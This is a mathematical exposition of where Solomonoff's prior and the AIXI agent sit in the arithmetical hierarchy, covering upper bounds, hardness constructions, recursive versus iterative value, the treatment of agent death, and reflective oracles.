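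*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places M and three variants in the hierarchy. The normalised version of M rescales the next-symbol probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. The measure mixture, written M̄, leaves out all programs that print only finitely many symbols. The third variant normalises M̄ by dividing it by the total probability that the computer prints forever.

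| Prior | Probability that the output begins with x | Probability of a continuation, given x |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ | Δ₂ |
| M, normalised | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
| M̄ | Π₂ | Δ₃ |
| M̄, normalised | Δ₃ | Δ₃ |

M(x) is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel and add 2⁻ⁿ whenever a program of length n has printed x. The probability of a continuation and AIXI's value with a fixed lifetime are both quotients of two lower semicomputable numbers, so they are limit computable.

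For M̄, we require the output to continue for n more symbols and let n grow:

M̄(x) = lim Σ M(xy) as n → ∞

where the sum runs over all sequences y of length n. The sum never rises as n grows, because programs that stop drop out of it. M̄(x) is therefore at least q exactly when every such sum is at least q, and for each n, a search can confirm that the sum exceeds any given number below q. This makes M̄ a Π₂ quantity, just like AIXI's value with a discounted infinite future.

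For example, suppose an environment shows the agent the computer's output one symbol at a time, and gives a single reward of 1 at the step when the output has matched all of x. Before discounting, the expected reward is M(x) if every reward received counts, and M̄(x) if rewards count only in histories that never end.

Leike and Hutter also prove that none of the levels in this table can be lowered, although for M̄ and its normalised version they show this only for specially built universal computers.

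M is not computable. If it were, we could compute a sequence whose next symbol always has probability below 0.6 under M. Either 0 or 1 always has probability at most 1/2, so a close enough approximation of M's probabilities would identify a symbol below 0.6. The first t symbols would then have probability at most 0.6ᵗ. But some program of length n would print the whole sequence, so this probability could never fall below 2⁻ⁿ.

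The probability of the next symbol under M is not lower semicomputable either. Leike's thesis gives a short proof by Tom Sterkenburg. If this probability were lower semicomputable, we could search for a continuation after which M gives the symbol 0 a probability above 1/2, and then append a 1. The search always succeeds, since the probability of another 0 rises above 1/2 after a long enough run of 0s. Repeating this would produce a computable sequence on which M gives the actual next symbol a probability below 1/2 infinitely often. This contradicts Solomonoff's theorem that M learns to predict every computable sequence.

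To show that M̄ may not be limit computable, Leike and Hutter build a computer that accepts three kinds of programs:

- 00 followed by p runs p on an ordinary universal computer.
- 01 followed by p does the same but exchanges the 0s and 1s in the output.
- A run of n + 1 ones followed by a zero prints those same symbols, then prints further 0s for as long as the n-th program on some list keeps printing.

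The first two kinds together give every sequence the same probability as its mirror image, with 0s and 1s swapped. So if the n-th program prints forever, M̄ is higher by 2^(−n−2) for n + 1 ones followed by a zero than for the mirror image. Otherwise the two are equal. For n = 3, the difference is either 1/32 or 0. If a program could produce converging estimates of M̄, it could also produce converging guesses about which programs print forever. No program can do this, because that set is not limit computable. In the journal article, Leike and Hutter leave open whether the result holds for every universal computer.

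### What changed between the 2015 paper and the later versions

The main table in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper lists optimal AIXI with discounting at Δ₄ and ε-optimal AIXI at Δ₃. The main tables in Leike's thesis and in Leike and Hutter's March 2018 journal article list them at Δ₃ and Δ₂. The bounds are lower because the later versions define value differently. By default, they use the recursive value, which counts every reward received. They cover the iterative value in a separate section, where the bounds are still Δ₄ and Δ₃.

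The 2015 paper presents the recursive value and its lower bounds on difficulty as an alternative, but Wyeth and Hutter now call the recursive definition the standard one. The later tables also no longer distinguish a fixed lifetime from an infinite discounted future, because both have the same upper bounds under the recursive value.

The symbols also differ between versions. In the 2015 version, V is the iterative value and W is the recursive value. The thesis and the journal article swap them, so a statement about V* in the 2015 version is a statement about W* in the other two.

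The thesis keeps the 2015 proof that the iterative value is Π₂, and only the journal article replaces it. The journal article also credits Daniel Filan with finding a problem in the earlier definition of environments. For a fixed lifetime, the 2015 paper correctly writes the value as f(m) · q/q′, but both later versions omit the factor q. This misprint does not affect the level, since the full quotient is still Δ₂.

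## Why AIXI cannot be made easier: lower bounds

To show that most of the upper bounds cannot be lowered, Leike and Hutter prove that certain policies are hard. A policy is Σₙ-hard if it could be used to answer every Σₙ question. More exactly, for every Σₙ set B there is a computable function that turns each number k into a history h and an action a, such that k belongs to B exactly when the policy takes action a after h. With a fixed lifetime, the function also supplies the lifetime. Πₙ-hardness is defined the same way, with Πₙ sets.

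A proof needs to encode only one set, as long as every other set in the class translates into it. The halting problem is such a set for Σ₁.

If a Σ₃-hard policy were in Δ₃, every Σ₃ set would be in Δ₃ too. That is false, so the policy's lowest possible level is Δ₄. Similarly, a Π₂-hard policy cannot be below Δ₃, and a Σ₁-hard policy cannot be computable. Values in this section are iterative, so rewards count only in histories that go on forever or, if the lifetime is fixed, in histories that reach the last step.

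### No AIXI is computable

Suppose some computable policy π is optimal in AIXI's mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter build an adversarial environment μ, which runs the program for π alongside the agent. The reward is 0 for as long as the agent does what π would do. From the first deviation onwards, the reward is 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. Since π is computable, μ is too, so ξ includes μ with some positive weight w.

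Now let the agent follow π in μ, so that all its rewards are 0. Let pₜ be the probability of the first t percepts under ξ. As t grows, pₜ never rises, and it never falls below w because μ alone contributes w, so it has a limit p ≥ w. After t steps, the probability under ξ of anything other than zeros forever is 1 − p/pₜ. The value of π in ξ cannot exceed this probability, so the value tends to 0.

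After t steps, μ has weight w/pₜ in the mixture ξ, which is at least w, and in μ a deviation earns 1 at every later step. The value of deviating in ξ is therefore at least w at every step. Once the value of π falls below w, deviating is better, so π is not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

Leike and Hutter derive the convergence to 0 from Hutter's general theorem that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy. Because μ is deterministic, the direct argument above is enough. It also works for the weaker sense of "optimal" that the iterative value requires, in which the agent only takes the first action of its best current plan. The agent earns nothing along this history, so an ending would have no earlier rewards to cancel, and the agent's successive plans therefore agree.

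For a fixed lifetime, the printed proof has a gap. It says to choose a lifetime m greater than t, but the policy depends on m, and therefore so do μ, w and t. We can close the gap by letting μ predict, at each step, the action that the agent would take if that step were its last. An agent at its last step simply maximises the next expected reward. The predicted action is worth at most 1 − pₜ/pₜ₋₁, and a different action is worth at least w/pₜ₋₁. The prediction can therefore be an optimal action at step t only if

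pₜ₋₁ − pₜ ≥ w

The probability starts at no more than 1 and stays at or above w, so it can drop by w on fewer than 1/w steps. For example, if w is 1/1,000, the supposed program gives a wrong action for some lifetime of at most 1,000 steps.

The theorem holds for every universal machine, since the proof uses nothing about the weights except that they are positive. It also holds however the agent breaks ties, because deviating is strictly better.

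### Discounted AINU

The next construction uses a single environment ν with two actions, α and β, and an agent that takes α when the two are tied. It can use the set of programs that print forever on at least one input. Program n is in this set if there is an input i such that, for every t, there is a k for which the program prints t symbols on input i within k steps. The set is therefore Σ₃, and every other Σ₃ set reduces to it.

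The environment first draws a hidden input i from 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probability 2^(−i−1). It then shows the agent fair coin tosses, as ones and zeros, until the first zero. All rewards so far are 0. If the agent has seen n ones and then a zero, its next action has these consequences:

- After α, every later reward is 0.
- After β, the agent receives 1 for each symbol that program n prints on input i, and no further percepts if the program stops printing.

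A program can simulate this environment by waiting for each symbol, so ν is lower semicomputable. As in the earlier example with a hidden input, β is worth more than 0 exactly when program n prints forever on some input, so in that case the agent must take β. Otherwise both actions are worth 0, and the tie-break makes the agent take α. We could therefore find out whether program 5 prints forever on some input by looking up the agent's action after 111110.

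This makes discounted AINU Σ₃-hard in ν, so the Δ₄ upper bound is the best possible. The result applies only to exact optimality. If program 5 prints forever on input 40 and on no other, β has value at most 2⁻⁴¹, and an ε-optimal agent can ignore β.

The tie-break matters because a very short program can follow the policy of always taking β, which is also optimal in ν since β is never worse than α. We can remove the dependence on the tie-break by making α run a program as well. Among programs that may use the oracle for Δ₃, let A contain those that output 0 when given their own number, and let B contain those that output 1. Both are Σ₃ sets, so we can change ν to make α worth more than 0 exactly when n is in A, and β worth more than 0 exactly when n is in B. Every optimal policy then takes α on A and β on B. No such policy is in Δ₃, however it breaks ties, because otherwise one of these programs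 could make the policy's action wrong, just as in the environment where the agent enters a program's number.

### AINU with a fixed lifetime

With a fixed lifetime, only finitely many steps count, so the environment cannot test whether a program prints forever. Leike and Hutter therefore let it test only whether program n halts on the hidden input i, and they swap the roles of the actions. Action β now always gives a reward of 1. Action α gives a reward of 1 if the program halts, and otherwise no further percept arrives.

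Suppose the lifetime is n + 2, so one reward is left after n ones and a zero. β is worth 1, and α is worth the total probability of the inputs on which program n halts. If program 5 halts on every input except 3, α is worth 1 − 2⁻⁴ = 0.9375 and the agent takes β. The two actions tie exactly when the program halts on every input, in which case the agent takes α.

"For every input there is a number of steps after which the program halts" is a Π₂ condition, and every Π₂ set reduces to the set of programs that satisfy it. AINU with a fixed lifetime is therefore Π₂-hard, which matches its upper bound of Δ₃. The 2015 paper only sketches this proof, but Leike gives it in full. Taking β every time is again optimal, and we can again remove the dependence on ties by attaching a test to each action. In the resulting environment, no optimal policy is in Δ₂.

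### Nearly optimal AIXI

Proving that ε-optimal policies are hard to compute requires two actions whose values differ by more than ε, whether the answer to the encoded question is yes or no. For AIXI, the environment must also be a mixture of all the candidate environments. Leike and Hutter meet both requirements by adding one environment to an ordinary universal mixture ξ and giving the added environment most of the weight.

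The new candidate ν copies ξ until the first observation of 0. If that comes after n ones, the next action determines the rest:

- After α, the agent receives 1/2 at every step.
- After β, the agent receives 1 at every step if program n halts. If the program never halts, no further percept arrives.

The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ

It still gives every original candidate a positive weight, one eighth of its weight in ξ, so it is a universal mixture. We can picture a corresponding machine that simulates ν if its first input bit is 0 and behaves like the ordinary machine if its first three bits are 111.

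Because ν copies ξ up to the decision, both give that history the same probability, so their weights stay in the ratio of four to one for every n. If ν used its own coin tosses instead, a run of a hundred ones could leave it with a negligible share of the weight, since ξ contains simpler explanations for such a regular sequence.

If the lifetime ends one step after the zero, only one reward is left. Given the history, the two weights must add up to 1, so they are 4/5 for ν and 1/5 for ξ. All we know about ξ's prediction for either action is that the expected reward lies between 0 and 1.

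| | Value of α in ξ′ | Value of β in ξ′ | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program n halts | at most 4/5 · 1/2 + 1/5 = 3/5 | at least 4/5 | β, by at least 1/5 |
| Program n never halts | at least 4/5 · 1/2 = 2/5 | at most 1/5 | α, by at least 1/5 |

Leike and Hutter leave the weights at 1/2 and 1/8, which gives the smaller gap

½ · 1 − ½ · ½ − ⅛ = ⅛

They choose ε = 1/9, just below it. With either calculation, a policy that is within 1/9 of the optimal value must take β if program n halts and α if it does not. Every ε-optimal policy for this AIXI therefore solves the halting problem, and ties play no part. (The printed formula for ν tests the action taken just before the zero appears. It should test the one just after.)

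For a discounted infinite future, only what follows β changes. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as program n keeps printing, and the percepts stop if the program stops printing. The iterative value of β in ν is therefore 1 if the program prints forever and 0 otherwise, so the table stays the same with "prints forever" in place of "halts". The set of programs that print forever is Π₂-hard, so every ε-optimal policy for this AIXI is also Π₂-hard and therefore not limit computable.

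The argument works only if ν's share of the mixture, s, is above 2/3, because the gap between the actions is at least s/2 − (1 − s), which is positive only above that threshold. A share of 99 per cent would guarantee a gap of at least 0.485. The same hardness therefore holds for any ε below 1/2 if we choose a machine that gives ν a large enough share.

### Where the bounds meet

The table compares the published bounds under the iterative value. The fifth column gives the lowest level that the hardness result leaves open.

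| Agent and policy | Future | Upper bound | Hardness | Lowest level left | Do they meet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AINU, optimal | Fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard | Δ₃ | Yes |
| AINU, optimal | Discounted | Δ₄ | Σ₃-hard | Δ₄ | Yes |
| AIXI, ε-optimal | Fixed lifetime | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard | Δ₂ | Yes |
| AIXI, ε-optimal | Discounted | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard | Δ₃ | Yes |
| AIXI, optimal | Fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Σ₁-hard | Δ₂ | No |
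| AIXI, optimal | Discounted | Δ₄ | Π₂-hard | Δ₃ | No |

The results for ε-optimal AIXI also apply to ε-optimal AINU, because AIXI's mixture is one of the environments that AINU may face. Each hardness result in the table holds for one chosen environment or machine.

The upper and lower bounds differ only for exactly optimal AIXI. Its lower bounds come from the ε-optimal case, since an optimal policy is also ε-optimal, and they miss the extra level that ties can add. The constructions for AINU get that level from exact ties between actions. In AIXI's mixture, the other environments might slightly favour one action at each history where such a tie is needed, which would break the tie, and the policy's choice would no longer reveal the answer.

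Leike and Hutter end the journal article with two questions about this gap. The first is whether AIXI's actions tie infinitely often in some universal mixture, which they expect would raise the lower bound. The second is whether some mixture has only finitely many ties, which would lower the upper bound. In such a mixture, a program could store an action for each tie and wait for the values to separate everywhere else. An exactly optimal policy would then be no harder to compute than an ε-optimal one, so with discounting it would be in Δ₃.

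A symmetric mixture answers the question about infinitely many ties and closes the gap for at least one machine. Let ξˢ be the environment that treats α as β and β as α at the step right after the first observation of 0, and otherwise behaves like ξ. In an equal mixture of ξ and ξˢ, both actions at that step lead to exactly the same future. They therefore tie after n ones and a zero, for every n. Ties alone prove nothing about difficulty, because these are easy to recognise. But we can now add the environment ν from the Σ₃ construction for AINU:

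ξ″ = ¼ξ + ¼ξˢ + ½ν

This mixture gives every candidate a positive weight, so it is universal in the same sense as ξ′. After n ones and a zero, with no reward so far, the symmetric part adds the same amount to the value of both actions. (The agent can plan for that part alone, since its later actions make no difference in ν.) Which action is better then depends only on ν, however small its share of the mixture has become. An exactly optimal AIXI for ξ″ must therefore solve the same decision problems as AINU, so it is Σ₃-hard if it breaks ties in favor of α. With the version of ν in which both actions run a program, no optimal policy is in Δ₃, however ties are broken. The upper bound of Δ₄ is therefore the best possible for this machine. By the same argument, the fixed-lifetime version of ν shows that the Δ₃ bound for exactly optimal AIXI with a fixed lifetime cannot be lowered in general.

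### Results for every machine and for one machine

The upper bounds and the incomputability of exactly optimal AIXI hold for every universal machine. The other lower bounds for AIXI are proved only for machines constructed for the proofs. They refute general claims, such as that every AIXI with discounting has a limit computable ε-optimal policy under the iterative value, but such a policy might still exist for a machine chosen for other reasons. On an ordinary machine, ν would have a tiny weight, and the other candidates could outweigh it at every history that matters.

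On every machine, nearly optimal policies are also incomputable if ε is small enough. Leike and Hutter do not prove this, but we can by adapting their adversarial environment. The new environment first tosses coins, shows the agent each result, and reads the results as the bits of a program. Once the program is complete, the environment treats it as a policy and acts as its adversary.

Take any computable policy π, and let ℓ be the length of its shortest program. The tosses spell out this program with probability 2^(−ℓ). Suppose this happens while the agent takes α throughout. The mixture ξ gives these observations a probability of at most C · 2^(−ℓ), where C depends on the machine but not on π, because a much higher probability would imply a shorter program for π. So if the new environment has prior weight w, its posterior weight is at least w/C. From here on, an agent that follows π receives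 only zeros in this environment. As before, the value of π tends to 0 along this history, while the value of deviating stays at least w/C. For any ε below w/C, no computable policy is within ε of the optimal value at every history.

This result does not carry over to policies judged only by their value at the start. We can build a machine that gives 99 per cent of the weight to an environment where the agent gets reward 1 while it follows a chosen computable policy, and 0 forever once it deviates. That policy has a value of at least 0.99 at the start, so it is within 0.01 of the optimum. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a general result of this kind. It measures a policy by its Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is essentially its value at the start in a universal mixture. With a suitable machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum,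 and an AIXI defined by a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

The choice of universal machine also affects AIXI more than it affects Solomonoff's predictor. In prediction, the initial weights matter less as data arrive. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* argues that AIXI can have no such guarantee, because the agent may never explore enough to correct a bad initial bias. We therefore cannot extend a hardness result from one machine to another by assuming that all universal machines lead to nearly the same agent.

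The lower bounds remain incomplete. In the abstract of their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter announced upper and corresponding lower bounds, but in the abstract of the journal version they claim corresponding lower bounds only "in most cases". More recently, Wyeth and Hutter proved that when every reward received counts, AIXI's optimal value at the start is lower semicomputable, which is stronger than limit computable. They note that this does not directly improve the known result on ε-optimal policies, and they do not address the lower bounds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still relies on Leike's thesis for the incomputability of AIXI. For a universal machine not specially built to make the problem hard, the published results place exactly optimal AIXI with discounting somewhere from Δ₂ to Δ₄.

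## Changing the definition so that a discounting agent can be approximated

If value is iterative, then on some universal machines no program can even converge to a nearly optimal policy for AIXI with a discounted infinite future. Leike and Hutter remove this obstacle by having the agent maximise the recursive value instead, which counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the interaction continues afterwards.

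### Rewards that count only for survivors

Suppose the agent makes a single choice at step 1. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, the first step has a tenth of the total weight, so the values are:

| First action | Recursive value | Iterative value |
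|---|---|---|
| α: reward 1, then the end | 0.1 | 0 |
| β: reward 0.01, then zeros forever | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The iterative agent chooses the reward of 0.01. Leike and Hutter prove this with any positive number in place of 0.01, so an iterative agent may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward available. The agent makes the same choice if its lifetime is fixed at two or more steps, because no history that begins with α reaches step 2.

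The iterative definition came from game-playing programs, which search to the end of a line of play and pass the result back. This works as long as every line of play ends. Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether an environment can really end, and prefer the recursive value because it makes the agent easier to compute.

The recursive value also removes a conflict between an agent's earlier and later plans. In the two-step example, the iterative agent prefers the safe action at the start and the risky one a step later. The recursive value ranks the risky action higher both at the start (0.75 to 0.6) and a step later (0.5 to 0.2). Rewards already received no longer depend on survival, so the Bellman equation holds and some policy is optimal at every history.

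### Why the level falls

Take a history h that ends just before step t in an environment ν, and let

N(m) = ν(h) · max over π of E[ γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ | h ]

where a reward that never arrives counts as 0. The optimal recursive value is the limit of N(m)/(Γₜ · ν(h)) as m grows.

If rewards are non-negative, N(m) never falls, because moving from m to m + 1 only adds the rewards of one more step. Under the iterative value, by contrast, an ending at step m + 1 would cancel all the rewards the agent had earned before it.

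Let φ(m, k) be estimates that rise towards N(m) as k grows. For any fraction q,

lim N(m) > q ⟺ there are m and k such that φ(m, k) > q

A search can confirm this condition, so the numerator is lower semicomputable. The denominator Γₜ · ν(h) is lower semicomputable too. The value is therefore a quotient of two lower semicomputable quantities, as it is with a fixed lifetime, so it is limit computable (Δ₂).

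In the earlier example where all rewards arrive in the first 29 steps, the iterative value depended on whether a program P prints forever. The recursive value is 0.953 either way, so calculating it doesn't require knowing whether P does.

Leike and Hutter's proof assumes that rewards are non-negative, but the value is Δ₂ even without this assumption. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, those after step m can change the recursive value by at most Γₘ₊₁/Γₜ. A program with a halting oracle can compute the tail sums and the probabilities of histories to any accuracy, because they are lower semicomputable. It can therefore choose a late enough cut-off and approximate the value with a finite calculation, as an ordinary program does for AIMU.

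The conversion rules then give the levels of the policies. The table shows Leike and Hutter's results for the recursive value, which are the same for a fixed lifetime and for a discounted infinite future.

| Agent and policy | Upper bound | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| AINU, optimal | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard |
| AINU, ε-optimal | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI, optimal | Δ₃ | Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI, ε-optimal | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard |

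With discounting, each upper bound is one level lower than its iterative counterpart. AIMU's levels don't change, because its environment never ends and the two values are equal.

As before, the hardness results hold for one chosen environment or machine. The earlier proof that ε-optimal AIXI is Π₂-hard relied on an action that gave reward only if a program printed forever. Under the recursive value with γ = 0.9, a program that prints 29 symbols and then stops gives the agent 95 per cent of the full reward, so the agent's choice can no longer be used to decide whether the program prints forever. It can still be used to decide whether a program ever halts, which makes the policy Σ₁-hard.

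The table leaves a gap between Δ₂ and Δ₃ for exactly optimal AIXI. We can close this gap for at least one machine by adding the environment that tests whether a program halts on every input to the symmetric mixture from the last section. An exactly optimal policy that breaks ties in favour of α is then Π₂-hard, so it cannot be below Δ₃.

### Death with a reward of zero

The recursive value requires a decision about what value to give an ending. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets lost probability as the probability that the agent dies. As noted earlier, an ending is equivalent to receiving reward 0 forever, so the agent behaves as if death had value 0, although its definition doesn't state this value.

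In an environment that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the normalised value of every policy by c, so the best policy stays the same. If the environment may end, the constant reaches only agents that are still alive:

new value = old value + c · S(π)

S(π) is the expected share of the remaining discount weight that an agent following π lives through. A negative c therefore most penalizes policies that keep the agent alive for a long time.

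Wyeth and Hutter call their environment with one safe and one dangerous action "perilous". The original version has rewards of 1 and 2 instead of 1/2 and 1, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. The safe policy survives for all of the discount weight and the dangerous policy for a third of it. These fractions determine how shifting the rewards changes each policy's value.

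| Added to every reward | Safe and dangerous rewards | Always safe | Always dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1/2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −2 | −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 |

The ranking reverses as soon as we subtract more than 1/2, while both rewards are still positive. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not reverse the ranking, because it leaves 0 unchanged.

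Martin and colleagues prove two general results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are non-negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that would certainly kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such a fatal action whenever one is available. They suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

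We can avoid the dependence on 0 by giving death an explicit reward d at every later step, and shifting d by the same amount as the other rewards. The agent then ranks policies as a recursive agent would after subtracting d from every reward. This doesn't raise the level, because the argument with the halting oracle allows negative rewards. But someone has to choose d, and the choice can matter a lot, as it does in the perilous environment.

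AIXI also has to estimate how likely death is, and it can learn only from histories in which it survived. Suppose the true environment has a 1/2 risk of death at every step, and AIXI's list also contains a normalised version with the same percepts and no risk. Each step the agent survives halves the weight of the risky candidate relative to the safe one, so after ten steps the ratio has fallen by a factor of 1,024.

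Martin and colleagues prove that in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on its own history tends to 0 with probability 1. If an agent survives forever, then with probability 1 the risks it faced have a finite sum, so its true risk also tends to 0. The result is therefore less surprising than they suggest when they describe it as happening regardless of the true risk. Errors in the estimate matter at finite ages, when an agent that has survived by luck may already regard a dangerous environment as safe.

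AIXI need not conclude that it is safe whatever it does. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. Because it never jumps, it gets no evidence against the candidate in which jumping is fatal and may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

### Lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter also develop the other reading of lost probability, in which a candidate environment has merely stopped making predictions. The agent then knows only part of a probability distribution. If a candidate gives the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to 1/2, the other half could be divided among them in any way. The semimeasure therefore represents the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

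To choose a policy, the agent needs a rule for such sets. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a non-negative utility function u and a semimeasure ν, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

For a probability measure, this integral is the ordinary expected utility. For a semimeasure, if a history stops, its probability of stopping there counts towards ν(u ≥ b) only if every possible continuation has a utility of at least b. Each stopped history therefore gets the utility of its worst continuation, and the integral is the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set.

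If all rewards are non-negative and 0 is one of them, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, and the Choquet integral equals the recursive value without normalisation. In the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. The dangerous policy can expect to live through a third of the weight, and the other two thirds now earn 1 per unit, which gives

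2/3 + 2/3 · 1 = 4/3

Wyeth and Hutter note only that the Choquet value exceeds 2/3. It also exceeds the safe policy's value of 1, so using it reverses the choice.

The Choquet value solves the problem of shifted rewards, because adding a constant to every reward also adds it to the worst continuation. But the value depends on which rewards are on the list of percepts, even if the environment never gives them. If we add a reward of 0 to the list in the perilous environment and change nothing else, the dangerous policy's value drops from 4/3 to 2/3 and the safe policy is best again.

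Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Another option is to normalise the probabilities, as in the normalised version of Solomonoff's prior. Normalising removes the danger in the perilous environment.

| Treatment of lost probability | Always safe | Always dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Death with reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
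| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

Computability does not help us choose among the three treatments. For discounted rewards, a program with a halting oracle can compute all three values for AIXI's mixture to any accuracy, so each treatment has limit computable ε-optimal policies.

The treatments do differ in whether a program can approximate from below the optimal value at the start. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can if stopped histories get the utility of their worst continuation and the utility function is non-negative, lower semicomputable and continuous. One such function assigns each history its largest single discounted reward.

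This works because a program approximates the probabilities from below. Early on, it may have computed only the probability of a short history, and it has to treat that history as ending there. Later, it moves part of this probability to longer histories. If histories that end get the worst possible score, this correction can only raise the estimate.

If ending is better than some way of continuing, the correction can lower the estimate. This happens with the recursive value when rewards can be negative, because ending spares the agent later losses. If no reward is positive, a program can instead approximate the value from above. With rewards of both signs, the value is in general only limit computable.

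### Reflective oracles

For all of these agents, exact optimality is still one level harder to compute than approximate optimality, because a program must determine whether two actions tie. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, avoid this test with a reflective oracle, which may answer at random when two actions tie.

A query to the oracle consists of a program T that can toss coins, an input x and a fraction p. The question is whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. In all other cases it may give either answer or choose at random. These cases arise when the probability of output 1 is exactly p, or when T may run forever without an output.

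The program T may query the oracle, even about T. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes or always answered no. If it answers by a fair coin toss, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed.

To choose between actions α and β after a history h, the agent uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

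(V*(h, α) − V*(h, β) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may give any answer, and both actions are optimal. One query is therefore enough to act optimally, although the agent never learns whether there was a tie.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their program lists all queries and builds tables of answers. The k-th table covers the first k queries and rounds the answer probabilities to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The program checks this table for contradictions by running the machines for k steps, and backtracks when it cannot extend a table. Each table has only finitely many extensions of the next size, and because a reflective oracle exists, there is an infinite sequence of consistent tables,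 each extending the previous one. The program therefore backtracks to each table size only finitely often, and the answers converge.

An agent with this oracle has an exactly optimal policy whose action probabilities are limit computable. Leike and colleagues point out that deterministic optimal policies are typically not computable with the oracle. They are still limit computable, because a program can estimate the probability that the randomised policy takes α, switching its guess to α when the estimate rises above 3/4 and to β when it falls below 1/4. Once the estimate has converged, the guess stays fixed on an optimal action. An agent can therefore be exactly optimal at Δ₂ instead of Δ₃.

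However, this agent is not the classical AIXI, because its list of environments is different. The list contains the environments that a program can compute with the oracle's help. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when the oracle is limit computable, the list includes every computable environment that never ends and some incomputable ones. All environments in the list then have limit computable percept probabilities.

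The oracle also turns every semimeasure into a probability measure by distributing the lost probability among the percepts. If the only rewards are 1 and 2, the oracle must assign the dangerous action in the perilous environment an average reward between 1.5 and 2. An agent that relies on these probabilities always takes the dangerous action, whichever reflective oracle it uses.

Leike and colleagues designed the construction for agents that have to predict one another. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of agents who expect the others to use policies from that class. The policies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle form such a class. Computable policies don't, because an agent that is optimal against a mixture of all of them is usually not computable.

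Wyeth and colleagues extend the result from two symbols to any finite number of actions and percepts, and they correct the earlier treatment of games whose rules the players know. They also show that some limit computable policies learn to play nearly best responses to one another in any computable game. All players must use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts.

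### Convergence without a known rate

Leike and Hutter set out to find a perfect agent that is limit computable, and they conclude that recursive AIXI is one. Given any history, a program can keep improving its choice of action, and after some finite time the choice is nearly optimal and stays so. But they acknowledge that nobody knows when the program has run long enough.

No algorithm can compute how long to wait at each history. If one could, a program could wait that long and then act, so the policy would be computable. The adversarial environments from the last section rule out a computable policy on every machine when ε is small enough, and the same argument works for the recursive value.

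The machine built to encode the halting problem shows why the approximation can be slow. After n ones and a zero, β is the better action exactly when program n halts. If program 5 halts after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the guess after five ones and a zero may stay wrong until the calculation has simulated all 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

We can, however, limit how often the guess changes. Suppose that rewards are non-negative and that a program approximates the numerator of each action's value from below, along with the denominator Γₜ · ν(h). Let d be its first positive estimate of the denominator. It keeps one action as its guess, and switches to the action with the highest estimate only when that estimate is ahead by more than δ times the current estimate of the denominator. Estimates never fall, so the highest estimate rises by more than δd from one switch to the next. It can never exceed Γ₁, so there are at most

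Γ₁/(δd)

switches, and the final guess is within δ of the best action. If the weights add up to 1, δ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the guess changes at most 1,000 times. (For an ε-optimal policy, δ has to shrink from step to step, as before.) Leike and Hutter do not give this bound. It makes nearly optimal recursive AIXI easier to approximate than limit computability alone requires, but it says nothing about how long the program takes to make its last change.

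A real agent has to stop calculating and act at some point. If it stops after a computable number of stages at every step, its policy is computable but is not near-optimal at some histories.

Leike and Hutter's own paper gives a reason to doubt their claim that only a limit computable ideal can guide practical research. It mentions impressive applications that AIXI had already inspired, citing a 2011 approximation that uses Monte Carlo methods. That work appeared four years before Leike and Hutter showed which versions of AIXI are limit computable, so researchers could use AIXI as a guide without knowing whether it was limit computable.
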